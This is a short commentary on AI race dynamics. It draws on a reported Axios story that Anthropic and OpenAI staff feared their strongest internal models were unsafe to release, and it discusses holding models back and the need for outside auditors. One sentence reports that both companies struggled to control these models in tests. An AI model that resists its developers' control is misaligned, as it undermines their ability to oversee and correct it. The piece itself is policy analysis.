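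In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for legislation and listed steps that Anthropic had taken voluntarily. On 24 November, Axios reported that many staff at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*). Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones and had struggled to control them in tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop.

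OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back, but added that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. The article may overstate how widespread these fears are, because worried employees are more likely than satisfied ones to talk to a reporter. Even so, both companies accepted that safety might delay their products in the middle of a price war.

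A company can hold back a release without pacing its development, however. It can keep a model private because the model is dangerous, because rivals would copy it, or because it is most valuable for speeding up the company's own research. In the last case, the public sees fewer new models while the race gets faster. Rivals cannot tell from outside which reason applies.

Plans for outside auditors followed in December. Auditors could tell rivals whether a company was really slowing down, but only if they had access to its unreleased models and training plans, not just its finished products.
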